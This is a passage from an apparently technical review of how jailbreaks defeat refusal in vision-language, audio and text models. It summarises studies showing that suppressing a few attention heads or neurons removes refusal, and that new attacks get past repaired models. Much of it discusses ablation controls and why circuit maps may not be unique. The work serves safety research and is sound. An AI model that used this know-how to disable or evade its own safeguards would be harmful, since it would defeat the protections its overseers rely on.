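Yin and colleagues then suppressed the weakened heads on plain requests, without any attack text. Suppressing eight heads was enough to raise the success rate of harmful requests to 95.0% in Llama-3-8B and 81.6% in Llama-2-7B. This resembles the reverse test, except that they pushed the heads by a fixed amount rather than inserting the values produced by an attack. The matching restore test would keep the attack text and give the 21 heads the outputs they had on the plain request. If the model refused again,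 that would show that the attack depends on suppressing those heads.

These attacks also weaken the harm signal without removing it. Average activation in the middle layers of Llama-2-7B fell from 0.397 on plain harmful requests to 0.222 under attack, a drop of 44%. Ablating the strengthened heads lowered it further, to 0.181. Both accounts could therefore be partly right about the same model.

*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, reports a similar mixture across five text models and seven types of jailbreak. The attacks suppressed components that produce refusals and amplified components that support agreement, and the model's representation of the request moved towards the region of safe requests. The evidence linking the component changes to this shift is correlational. Like head B in the example above, the amplified components could be missing from a map built by ablation.

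### A separate jailbreak state

The third account, from *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, is that a jailbroken VLM is in its own internal state, distinct from the refusal state, and that an image can push an input from the refusal state into the jailbroken one.

To measure the push, the researchers define a direction d that runs from the refusal state to the jailbreak state. If Δh is the change in activation caused by adding the image, the jailbreak-related shift is

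s = Δh · d / ‖d‖

Suppose Δh is (3, 4) and d points along the first axis. The shift along d is 3, and the 4 along the other axis is an effect of the image unrelated to the jailbreak. The defence removes the 3 and keeps the 4.

Removing the shift makes the model safer, which is causal evidence from VLMs. However, the direction d is built from the difference between failed and successful attacks, so successful attacks will tend to lie further along it whatever mechanism produced them. The researchers call their view the "recognize-but-fail-to-refuse hypothesis". It is similar to the second account but adds the claim that the activations move into a distinctive state. A model could fail to refuse without entering such a state.

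### Using the restore test to choose between the accounts

The accounts predict different results from restoring upstream components. If the image stops the model from detecting the harm, restoring the position along a harmfulness direction in the middle layers should bring back refusal. If the model detects the harm but fails at a later stage, restoring that position should have little effect because the attack will have barely changed it. The experimenter would then have to restore heads that carry the signal onwards. If there is a separate jailbreak state, restoring the position along d should recover refusals that neither of the other interventions recovers.

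Restoring the refusal direction just before the answer can't distinguish between the accounts, because refusal would return under all three. The failure may have started at any earlier point, so the search should begin with the harm signal and move towards the output. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in text models. These are a natural starting point, although a researcher would have to refit them on the VLM and check them on images.

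A single average could hide differences between requests. Suppose the model goes back to refusing 52 of the 96 requests in the invented case when the experimenter restores the harmfulness direction, and most of the others only when the experimenter restores a group of heads. The first account would then describe about half of the failures and the second most of the rest. Grouping the requests by type, such as those with written words and those with photographs, might show why they differ.

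### Repair as a practical test

A map that identifies what the attack changes should help to repair the model. A convincing repair lowers attack success without making the model refuse many more harmless requests or lose other abilities. Researchers have tried repairs ranging from changes to single directions to permanent changes in the weights.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CARE that removes directions while the model runs. It searches for directions u with the largest ratio

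λ = (variance along u on malicious inputs) / (variance along u on harmless inputs)

A direction with a variance of 6 on malicious inputs and 2 on harmless ones has a λ of 3. CARE removes the 256 highest-ranked directions and partly replaces them with values from harmless inputs. It does this for image and text signals and combines the results.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, change the weights of text models. They first score every output channel of the MLPs with EAP-IG, the gradient method for ranking connections, by comparing harmful prompts followed by a refusal phrase with the same prompts followed by a compliant one. They keep the top 15% or 20% of channels, which hold less than 5% of the model's weights. They then train two copies of the model, one to refuse and one to comply, and allow only the selected weights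 to change. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two copies, the repaired model has weights

θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ₊ − θ₋)

where θ₀ are the original weights and α is the strength of the edit. The result runs like any other model, with no extra step for each request.

*From Detection to Refusal* reports a simpler edit, which itself required no training. The researchers doubled the output of the top 3% of heads for detecting harm and for refusing. In some models, they also multiplied the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5.

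For audio, Liao and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and train small added networks, called adapters, in the later layers. A gate uses the activations in a middle layer to switch the adapters on when the input looks risky.

The table shows these repairs and ShiftDC. The figures for the circuit-restricted edit and the weight scaling are averages calculated from the published results. An attack counts as successful if the input got neither a safe answer nor a refusal.

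| Repair and model | Attack success, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after | General ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShiftDC, LLaVA-1.5-7B (pictures of text) | 69.3% → 39.7% | change of 0.4 points or less | MM-Vet: 30.5 → 30.4 |
| CARE, Qwen2.5-VL (optimised image noise) | 69.4% → 3.3% | 15.1% → 21.9% | MMBench after repair: 82.2% |
| Circuit-restricted edit, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% → 21.7% | 1.2% → 5.6% | MMLU: 63.1% → 63.1% |
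| Weight scaling, six text models | 56.8% → 29.3% | 34.1% → 41.3% | MMLU: 59.0% → 56.2% |
| Gated adapters, six audio models | 17.9% → 0.4% | 16.9% → 23.2% | no separate test |

The rows aren't comparable because the attacks and harmless requests differ. CARE's 21.9%, for example, comes from harmless requests written to look harmful. On three ordinary benchmarks, the repaired model refused at most 2.5% of questions. All the repairs worked to some degree, and all but ShiftDC made the models noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests.

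Some side effects also don't show up in averages. The circuit-restricted edit left MMLU scores almost unchanged, but the version of Llama-3.1-8B edited to refuse sexual content fell from 73.9% to 65.4% on a test of following instructions. Weight scaling lowered Qwen2.5's score on a test of physical reasoning from 79.2% to 71.6% and raised Mistral's refusal of harmless requests from 31.6% to 48.3%. With CARE, the choice of harmless examples affected how much performance the model lost. Adding 500 more varied photographs raised the repaired model's scores on three benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.4 points.

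A repair also has to be tested on attacks prepared against the repaired model. In *From Detection to Refusal*, weight scaling raised Qwen2.5's rate of safe answers from 27% to 89% on attacks prepared for the original model. On new attacks prepared against the edited model, the rate was 70%, compared with 30% for the original model in that test. The edited version of Guanaco, another text model, answered safely 45% of the time on the old attacks and 18% on the new ones. The edit still helped, but the new attacks got past much of the protection. Kasliwal and colleagues used only attacks prepared for other models, so their 21.7% might rise in such a test.

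### Why a successful edit may not confirm the map

A well-known objection to treating repair as evidence for a map is that an edit can add a new mechanism that produces the desired answer, wherever the original mechanism was. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues edited facts stored in text models and found that the layers where causal tracing located a fact were a poor guide to where an edit would work best.

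The same could happen with refusal. In the example at the start of this section, doubling A from 4 to 8 gives a margin of 3 under attack, so the repair restores refusal even though the attack works entirely through B.

CARE may be a case of this kind. To locate the important parts of Qwen2.5-VL, it compared how well different layers separate safe inputs from unsafe ones, then blocked attention, MLPs or a key layer. On requests about physical harm, blocking changed attack success by no more than about 6 points in any condition. The repair lowered attack success by more than 50 points on the noise attacks. The attacks differ, but the repair's large effect hardly confirms the localisation, because the blocking had so little effect.

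The audio adapters provide a clearer comparison. Liao and colleagues tested them without the gate on Qwen2-Audio, placing them either in the later layers only or in every layer, and the results were almost the same. In both versions, unsafe answers stayed at or below 2.2% on all three sets of attacks, and refusal of harmless requests rose by about 22 points. Adding the gate reduced that rise to 5.3 points. When the repair acted mattered more than where the adapters were placed, so their location is weak evidence of where refusal had failed. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that training random neurons in VLMs improved safety almost as much as training the neurons they had selected.

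Kasliwal and colleagues tested the objection more directly with an inverse-circuit control. They applied the same procedure to the lowest-scoring channels, keeping the number of channels, training data and edit strength the same. They also trained an edit without selecting among the MLP output channels. The table gives averages over the five harm categories, calculated from the published results.

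| Channels edited | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful refused | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless refused | Gemma-3-4B: harmful refused | Gemma-3-4B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| Lowest-scoring | 44.7% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 8.2% |
| Highest-scoring (the circuit) | 65.0% | 5.6% | 69.0% | 5.6% |
| All | 65.0% | 8.3% | 65.9% | 5.2% |

In Llama, the location of the edit matters. Editing the circuit raised refusal of harmful requests by 39 points, about twice as much as editing the lowest-scoring channels. It also matched the refusal rate of the unrestricted edit, with fewer refusals of harmless requests. In Gemma, editing the lowest-scoring channels produced 92% of the gain from editing the circuit. It did better than the circuit edit on health requests, with 62.6% refused against 52.2%, but caused many more false refusals there. An edit to the channels that the method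 ranked as least relevant to refusal could therefore have looked like a successful repair.

The control may be too weak, because Kasliwal and colleagues tuned the strength α for the circuit and reused it for the lowest-scoring channels, which might have performed better at a different α. They also ran each experiment only once. Their conclusion that the scoring method finds causally relevant components has reasonable support in Llama but weak support in Gemma.

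These results qualify Hase and colleagues' objection but do not remove it. Localisation can make an edit more effective or reduce its side effects, but the benefit varies between models, and an edit in the wrong place can work nearly as well. A fair comparison would tune each edit separately until the edited models all refuse the same share of harmful requests, then compare how often the models refuse harmless requests, their general ability and their resistance to new attacks.

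Even a clear advantage for the circuit would show only that these components are a good place to strengthen refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues found their channels by comparing refusal phrases with compliant ones, so an attack might work without changing those channels. In the invented case, a company could learn more by running the restore test on the original model before repairing it. If the mapped components have a mediated share of 54%, undoing exactly the attack's changes to them should raise refusal from 40% to about 66%. A repair that raises it to 85% must also compensate for parts of the attack that the map doesn't cover.

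## Controls that an ablation result needs

Much of the evidence for a component map is that ablating the components made refusal collapse. This result can mislead, because a damaged model also stops refusing, and a model that has started to decline in different words can appear to have stopped.

In the invented case, the VLM refuses 176 of 200 harmful requests when they come with a blank image. Suppose a researcher ablates 50 mapped neurons and refusals fall to 40. Before concluding that these neurons govern refusal, the researcher has to find out how the model responded to the 136 requests it no longer refused, and whether ablating 50 other neurons would have had the same effect.

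### General damage

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for refusal circuits in three text models using learned masks, the method behind SafeSeek. Two of the models had only been pretrained, without the later training that makes a model an assistant, but already refused some harmful requests. The selected circuits contained about 7,700 to 10,400 MLP neurons per model, fewer than 1% of the candidates. Yu and colleagues set these neurons to zero and sent each model 159 harmful requests. As a control, they repeated the test with a random set that matched the circuit's neuron count in each weight matrix.

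| Model | Refused: intact | Refused: circuit zeroed | Refused: random set zeroed | Answered harmfully: intact | Answered harmfully: circuit zeroed | Answered harmfully: random set zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.3% | 0.0% | 37.7% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.8% | 0.6% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

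A useful summary is the fraction of the drop that the random set reproduces:

random share = (intact − random) / (intact − circuit)

In Qwen, the random share is 38.4/60.4, or 64%, so zeroing almost any 10,000 neurons in these proportions might do most of what zeroing the circuit does. A reader who saw only the fall from 61.0% to 0.6% would credit the circuit with the whole fall. The random share is 32% in Llama. In Mistral, zeroing the random set made the model refuse slightly more.

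Ablating Qwen's circuit could not have lowered the refusal rate by more than 61 points, because the rate can't fall below zero. The remaining 22 points may therefore understate the circuit's contribution. The refusal margin has no such floor and might separate the two sets more clearly.

The Llama result shows why a refusal rate needs a second measure. Ablating the random set lowered the refusal rate by 18 points but raised harmful answers by less than one point. On balance, the lost refusals turned into something other than harmful answers, perhaps confused or evasive text. Zeroing the circuit raised harmful answers to about 90% in all three models, which is some evidence that the models could still write sensible text, though Yu and colleagues did not measure general ability after ablation.

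### How many random sets

Yu and colleagues ablated one random set per model, so the differences between the three models could come from the models themselves or from the particular sets drawn. Results from random sets can vary a great deal, as they did in the search for CLIP's text-reading heads.

With many random sets, the researcher can see where the mapped set falls among them. If the mapped set were no different from a random one, the chance of it ranking so high would be

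p = (1 + random sets with at least as large an effect) / (1 + random sets)

With a single random set, p can't be lower than 1/2. It takes at least 19 sets for p to reach 5% and 99 for it to reach 1%. In the invented case, 99 sets require 19,800 answers, which is feasible for a small model. For a larger one, the researcher could first measure the refusal margin for each set, then generate full answers for a sample of sets that includes the most damaging ones.

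Yu and colleagues made this kind of comparison for fine-tuning, not ablation. They trained Llama to be safer while updating either only the circuit or only a random set. After training, the model answered 11.3% of harmful requests with the best of 18 random sets and 8.8% with the worst of four circuit runs. Every circuit run therefore beat every random set, which a single comparison could not have shown.

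Reporting the range across random controls can also stop a weak result from looking like a finding. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a set of sound frequencies that an earlier defence had singled out. Suppressing part of an attack's signal at those frequencies cut the attack's success rate to 15%, compared with an average of 17% for 20 random selections of the same energy and bandwidth. Success rates for the random selections ranged from 15.0% to 18.7%, so at least one worked about as well as the defence's frequencies, and Chen and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive.

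### Matching the size of what is removed

The same audit's main result concerns what "matched" should mean. Chen and colleagues examined claims that certain frequencies in altered speech make the audio model Qwen2-Audio comply with harmful requests. They divided the alteration into eight frequency bands and removed one at a time. Compliance fell from 76.7% to between 5% and 29%, depending on the band removed, which appears to rank the bands by importance.

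But each band's share of the alteration's energy predicted almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean an identical order), so most of the ranking could reflect how much each removal took away. When Chen and colleagues redrew the bands to hold equal energy, removing any one left compliance between 7% and 16%. A different judge scored these answers, so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable, but most of the difference between bands had disappeared. With 16 narrower bands, one still stood out, but they had no matched control at that resolution and treated the result as unresolved.

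Two edits that remove the same energy from a signal can change it by very different amounts. Removing a band that holds 19% of the energy moves the signal by √0.19, or 44% of its length. Turning the whole signal down until it has lost the same energy moves it by only 1 − √0.81, or 10%. Chen and colleagues found that turning the signal down in this way hardly affected compliance, and they rightly don't treat that as evidence about location, because the edit was several times smaller. They also found that removing the same energy from frequency points scattered across the spectrum did less damage than removing a solid band, so the arrangement of the removed parts matters too.

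The audit covers one attack on one model, but the problem carries over to neurons. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, an ablation replaces it with rᵢ, and the neuron writes along the vector dᵢ, then ablating a set of neurons in one layer changes the residual stream by a vector of length

‖Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ) dᵢ‖

Searches often select neurons with large activations, while a random neuron in the same layer may barely activate. Ablating 50 selected neurons can therefore remove much more activation than ablating 50 random ones. Matching control neurons by layer, as Li and colleagues did, does not correct for this, and neither does matching them by weight matrix, as in *SafeEvo*.

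The combined output of a group of neurons depends on their directions as well as their strengths. If 50 neurons each write 2 units, their sum has length 100 when they all write in the same direction, but only about 14 when their directions are unrelated. A thorough comparison would therefore use two kinds of control. One ablates random neurons with similar activations in the same layers, and the other subtracts a random vector from the residual stream, with the same length as the target neurons' combined output.

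### A change of wording or a change of decision

Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B, a text model, pass the tests described so far quite well. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) chose them from about 350,000 MLP neurons. They scored each neuron by multiplying how strongly it writes towards refusal openers by how much its activation changes when the harmful words in a request are altered. Ablating the 50 neurons lowered the refusal margin by 64% on the 16 requests used to find them and by 57% on 200 new ones. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%.

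Liu and colleagues then read the model's full answers to 520 harmful requests. The ablation had changed the form of 80% of the answers. In 296 cases, a warning that the act was illegal or unethical replaced a stock refusal, and in another 96 the answer became hedged or unclear. The model complied in only three cases, all with disclaimers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control which form of refusal the model uses, not whether it refuses.

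The margin could not have shown this, because an answer that begins "This is illegal" opens with neither a typical refusal word nor a typical compliance word. The margin can therefore fall while the decision stays the same. A search for stock refusal phrases would also miscount the 296 warnings as lost refusals. In audio models, Foo and Lee likewise found that the margin matched full answers least well under ablation.

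The definition of compliance can change the result just as much. In a smaller test within the same study, Liu and colleagues ablated 50 neurons and reported that the model then complied with 12 of 14 requests it had refused. That is hard to reconcile with three in 520 unless the smaller test counted many warnings as compliance.

An overall rate can also hide changes in the opposite direction. Of 17 requests about suicide, seven got an unclear answer before the ablation and a refusal after it. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the 50 neurons soften the phrasing of answers, and that a partly separate group of neurons handles this topic.

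The remedy is to sort full answers into categories before counting anything. In the invented case, the 136 requests that the model stopped refusing might divide into 80 warnings, 20 nonsensical answers and 36 harmful answers. Ablation would then have lowered the rate of stock refusals by 68 percentage points but raised harmful compliance by only 18. Only the rise in harmful compliance supports a claim about the model's decision. Answers generated with random sets ablated need to be sorted in the same way. Liu and colleagues generated no such answers because they thought a 0.2% change in the margin was unlikely to alter the text. That is reasonable for so small a change, but it would not be for a random effect as large as Qwen's in *SafeEvo*.

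### Checking that the intervention works

Researchers usually ablate a component with a hook, a short piece of code that runs when the model reaches a given layer and changes the values there. If the hook is in the wrong place, or the model discards the hook's output, the model runs normally and the component appears unnecessary.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) ablated each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers of 12) one at a time, and refusal never fell. It also stayed at 100% when Kwon ablated all the attention in a middle layer. These results could mean that refusal was robust or that the hook applying the ablations wasn't working. Kwon therefore compared the next-token scores with and without the hook. The vector of differences had a length of about 23 for a single head and 123 for the whole layer, so the hook worked. A length of 23 is still modest,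 since it amounts to a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per token across some 150,000 possible tokens.

Another control is to run an intervention that should change nothing. Yu and colleagues ran their ablation code with an empty mask and got exactly the original answers. Chen and colleagues replaced activations with identical copies 312 times and reproduced the original output every time. If the output had changed, the code itself would be altering the model, and this could be mistaken for an effect of the ablated components.

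### Reading the answers, including harmless ones

When Kwon removed the attention in the first layer, the answers became gibberish. None contained a refusal phrase, so a phrase counter would have recorded a complete loss of refusal. When Kwon removed the attention from all layers, the model produced the same string for every prompt, harmful or harmless. Kwon therefore requires an ablation to turn refusals of harmful requests into coherent compliance without comparable damage to answers to harmless requests.

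None of the ablations met that standard. Kwon repeated the layer test on Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, using 16 requests that it refused. Ablating the first of its 40 attention layers lowered refusal from 100% to 69% and made the text more repetitive. Ablating any other layer had no sizeable effect. Kwon concludes that these models have no single attention head or layer whose removal selectively stops refusal.

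This result doesn't rule out a refusal circuit. Kwon did not ablate MLP neurons or learned features, so the result doesn't conflict with the neuron searches. It is also compatible with circuits made of several heads, such as the 21 that Yin and colleagues suppressed together in Llama-3-8B. The result may not hold for other models. Liu and colleagues cite a study of Llama-2 in which ablating one head raised attack success from 4% to 64%.

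Ablating more components can end more refusals but also degrade the model's answers. In Llama-3.2-3B, Liu and colleagues found that ablating 50 neurons ended 5 of 12 refusals. Ablating 1,000 ended all 12, but about half of the answers were degraded. The researcher should therefore report answer quality at each number of ablated components, since the largest drop in refusals may occur because the model no longer works properly.

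Harmless test requests should include some that are close to the behaviour under study. Liu and colleagues give an example from flattery instead of refusal. Qwen3.5-2B gave up correct answers on 36.7% of 30 questions when a user challenged it, and ablating 20 neurons stopped this completely. However, ablating 10 neurons from the same search also cut the rate at which the model corrected false claims in users' questions from 51.5% to zero, measured on 200 questions. The neurons seem to make the model reconsider a claim, whether or not that helps.

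A general knowledge test could easily miss this kind of loss. For a refusal map in a VLM, nearby behaviours include saying that a picture does not show the answer and rejecting a question's false premise. If ablation stops these as well, the components may control declining in general, in which case "safety components" would be the wrong label for them.

### Zero, average or a value from another run

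The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the original value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a harmful request, 4 on average over harmless requests, and 3.5 on a harmless request with matching wording. Suppose also that each unit of activation adds 0.6 to the refusal margin.

| Replacement (invented case) | New activation | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3.0 |
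| Average over harmless requests | 4 | 0.6 |
| Value from the matched harmless request | 3.5 | 0.9 |

Setting the neuron to zero has by far the largest effect, but most of that effect comes from removing activity that the neuron also has on harmless requests. Later layers may depend on that constant activity for reasons unrelated to harm. Zero ablation is easy to reproduce and shows what happens when the neuron is inactive, but it is a poor measure of what the neuron's response to harm contributes.

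Replacing a neuron's value with its average preserves the constant part, but the result depends on which inputs are averaged. If half of them were harmful requests like this one, the average would be 4.5 and the fall would be only 0.3. The average can also be a value that the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half has an average of 5. Averaging many neurons separately can also produce a combination of values that never occurs.

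Swapping in values from a single run avoids impossible combinations among the replaced components. But the swap brings in everything that differs between the two inputs, including topic and phrasing, so it needs the closely matched pairs described earlier. The swapped values may also fit badly with the rest of the run that receives them. In one layer of Qwen2-Audio, Chen and colleagues found that the swapped-in activations differed in length from the originals by 71% on average. They repeated the experiment with the lengths matched, and the results agreed.

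Liu and colleagues zeroed the 50 neurons and, in a separate test, gave them their values from harmful requests while the model processed harmless ones. The second test reproduced 89.5% of the difference in margin and made the model refuse all six harmless requests they tested. Because the two methods agree, it is unlikely that zeroing alone caused the effect on the margin. It is still unclear whether the neurons control the decision on a harmful request, because the model's full answers still declined most harmful requests without these neurons.

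*SafeEvo* set both the circuit and the random sets to zero, so the comparison is fair. But zeroing itself may cause part of the random set's large effect in Qwen. Repeating the ablation with averages instead of zeros would test this. If the random set's share then fell well below 64%, the circuit's effect would look much more specific.

| Error | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | Random components also lower refusal | Ablate random sets with the same number and kind of components |
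| An unrepresentative random set | The random effect changes from one draw to the next | Use at least 19 random sets and report their range |
| Unequal size | The effect follows how much activation the ablation removes | Match random sets by layer and activation size; subtract a random vector of equal length |
| Changed wording | Stock refusals disappear but harmful answers stay rare | Sort full answers into refusals, warnings, unclear replies, nonsense and harmful answers |
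| Faulty hook | No ablation has any effect, or an empty one does | Check that a real ablation changes the next-token scores and an empty one changes nothing |
| Broken output | Refusal vanishes and harmless answers turn into nonsense | Read the answers to harmful and harmless requests |
| Loss of a related behaviour | The model also stops correcting false claims or admitting that it can't see something | Test behaviours close to refusal as well as general ability |
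| Unnatural replacement value | Zero has a large effect and an average has a small one | Repeat with averages and with values from a matched run |

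## Whether a different circuit would pass the same tests

Even if a mapped circuit passes every control against random components, another researcher who starts from a different sample of requests might find a different circuit that does equally well. Comparisons with random components can't rule this out, because the second circuit would outperform them too.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

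Researchers judge a circuit C in a full model G by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Faithfulness is the fraction F introduced with the refusal circuit in Qwen2.5-7B. It measures how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces when the rest of the model has corrupted values. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give 80% as the usual minimum.

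A circuit is complete if it includes every part that matters to the behaviour. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe a strict test and a simple one. The strict test removes the same components K from the circuit and from the full model, and requires similar outputs for every possible choice of K within C:

D(C∖K ‖ G∖K) ≈ 0

where D is the distance between two output distributions. A circuit of 50 components has about 10¹⁵ such choices, so researchers usually run the simple test. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check that D(G∖C ‖ G) is large.

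A minimal circuit has no unnecessary parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four levels of minimality. At the weakest, the circuit has at least one component whose removal breaks faithfulness. At the second, removing any single component breaks it. At the third, removing any group of components breaks it. At the strongest, no smaller faithful circuit exists anywhere in the model.

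They illustrate the levels with six nodes that compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Combining all six with ⊕ gives x₂. The first three nodes also give x₂, and removing any one of them makes the result wrong. But removing the second and third together leaves the first node, which gives x₂ by itself. Five different circuits in this network reach the third level: the first node alone, and four pairs such as the second and fourth nodes.

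### Two nodes and an OR

Even the strongest kind of minimality can leave a tie between circuits. The smallest example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) has an input X that is 0 or 1. Nodes A and B each copy X, and the output is A OR B, which is 1 if either node is 1.

Either A or B alone reproduces the output on every input when the other is set to zero. Both one-node circuits are perfectly faithful and as small as possible. We can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one, because exchanging A and B leaves the model unchanged.

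Interventions on single nodes reveal the redundancy. The table compares the full model's output with what each circuit predicts.

| Input and intervention | Full model | Circuit {A} | Circuit {B} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

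Only the circuit with both nodes is right in every row. The simple completeness test would also reveal the missing node here, because the model still works without A.

That test fails if a third node, Z, also copies the input and the output becomes Z AND (A OR B). The circuit {Z, A} then passes faithfulness, simple completeness (removing it from the model stops the behaviour) and minimality (it needs both nodes), but so does {Z, B}. {Z, A} would fail the strict completeness test, because removing A disables the circuit but not the full model, which still has B.

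Refusal could easily have this structure, with Z as a late refusal direction and A and B as two heads that respond to harm. A map showing only Z and A would wrongly imply that suppressing A ends refusal. It also wouldn't show if an update to the model disabled B. Refusal rates might not change, but A would no longer have a backup, so an attack on A alone would then succeed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every circuit that fits, in this case "either A or B is enough", instead of choosing one arbitrarily. This example is easy because we know which nodes to test. In a large network, backups may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that separate them is an open problem.

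### Counting the explanations in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. This gave 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

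They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if giving them their values from another input changed the network's output exactly as the same intervention changed the algorithm's. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Richer interventions resolved the OR example, but they don't guarantee a unique answer in general.

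As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These counts treat two circuits as different even if they differ by only one connection, and the networks are much smaller than a language model. Training a network on several tasks at once also reduced the number of explanations, so a model that does many things may have fewer alternatives. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why.

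### Patching in both directions

Most discovery methods are likely to miss backups. Chen and colleagues explain this by sorting connections into three kinds. In an AND gate, the receiving component needs all its inputs. In an OR gate, any one is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share. The usual search starts from a normal run and inserts corrupted values one at a time. The opposite search starts from a corrupted run and restores normal values.

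| Gate | Corrupting one input of a normal run | Restoring one input of a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The effect disappears, so the search finds the input | Nothing changes, so the search misses it |
| OR | Nothing changes, so the search misses it | The effect returns, so the search finds it |
| ADDER | The effect shrinks, so the search finds it | Part of the effect returns, so the search finds it |

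ACDC and learned masks usually keep one arbitrary edge of an OR gate when they only corrupt values, and EAP keeps none. Faithfulness tests don't reveal that an OR gate's other edges are missing, because a circuit needs only one edge from each gate to pass.

Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches. They label an edge AND if it turns up only in the corruption search, OR if only in the restoration search, and ADDER if in both. They tested the labels on GPT-2 small with the Mary-and-John sentences that Gong and colleagues also used. Removing one edge of an OR gate had little effect, while removing one edge of an AND gate did as much damage as removing two. For ADDER gates, removing a second edge added substantially to the damage. The OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, as expected of backups.

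On three tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, removing a circuit found in both directions damaged the model more than removing an ordinary circuit of the same size. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful. The labels are approximate. If one search keeps many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges get the wrong label, so the two searches should keep about the same number.

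In the invented case, the two searches apply the reverse test and the restore test described earlier to one edge at a time. An edge that matters only in the restore test is probably one of several backups for refusal, all of which the attack has suppressed.

### Circuits that change with the examples

Searching in both directions also made the circuits more consistent across 30 random seeds. At 1,000 edges on the Mary-and-John task, the average difference between two circuits fell by about 22 edges for ACDC, 90 for learned masks and only 5 for EAP. EAP always leaves out all the OR edges, so it makes no arbitrary choice among them that could vary between seeds. A circuit can therefore be stable from run to run and still omit backups.

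The choice of examples has a larger effect. Rai and colleagues made 32 versions of four text tasks, varying the syntax, complexity or subject while keeping the task the same. They used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit for each version, keeping the top 5% of edges. They then tested each circuit on 200 prompts from a related version and compared its faithfulness with that of the related version's own circuit. A circuit failed if its faithfulness was lower by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain.

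Tests on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B covered 136 pairs of task versions. In 43 pairs, the circuit found on each version also worked on the other. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. One task lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen, the circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

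Counting shared edges would not have predicted most of these failures. Rai and colleagues used the same overlap measure as Nikankin and colleagues. Before any correction for chance, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways, 0.55 for pairs that worked one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Two random circuits of this size would score about 0.03, so even the pairs that failed both ways had a lot in common.

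A high score on a mixed set of examples also doesn't show whether a circuit contains one mechanism or two. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, EAP-IG returned one circuit for Llama with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found on either task alone scored at most 0.12 on the other. About 15% of the mixed circuit's edges appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A set of attack images that includes both photographs and written words could likewise produce a refusal circuit that combines two mechanisms.

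The proposed remedy is to group the examples by their edge scores before averaging. This separated different tasks completely. It also separated the two versions in the seven pairs where both circuits failed, but in the other pairs it did not consistently do better than random grouping.

Paraphrasing the prompts can have a similar effect. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which EAP-IG circuits changed markedly when the same behaviour was defined with reworded prompts.

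### When the worse circuit gets the better score

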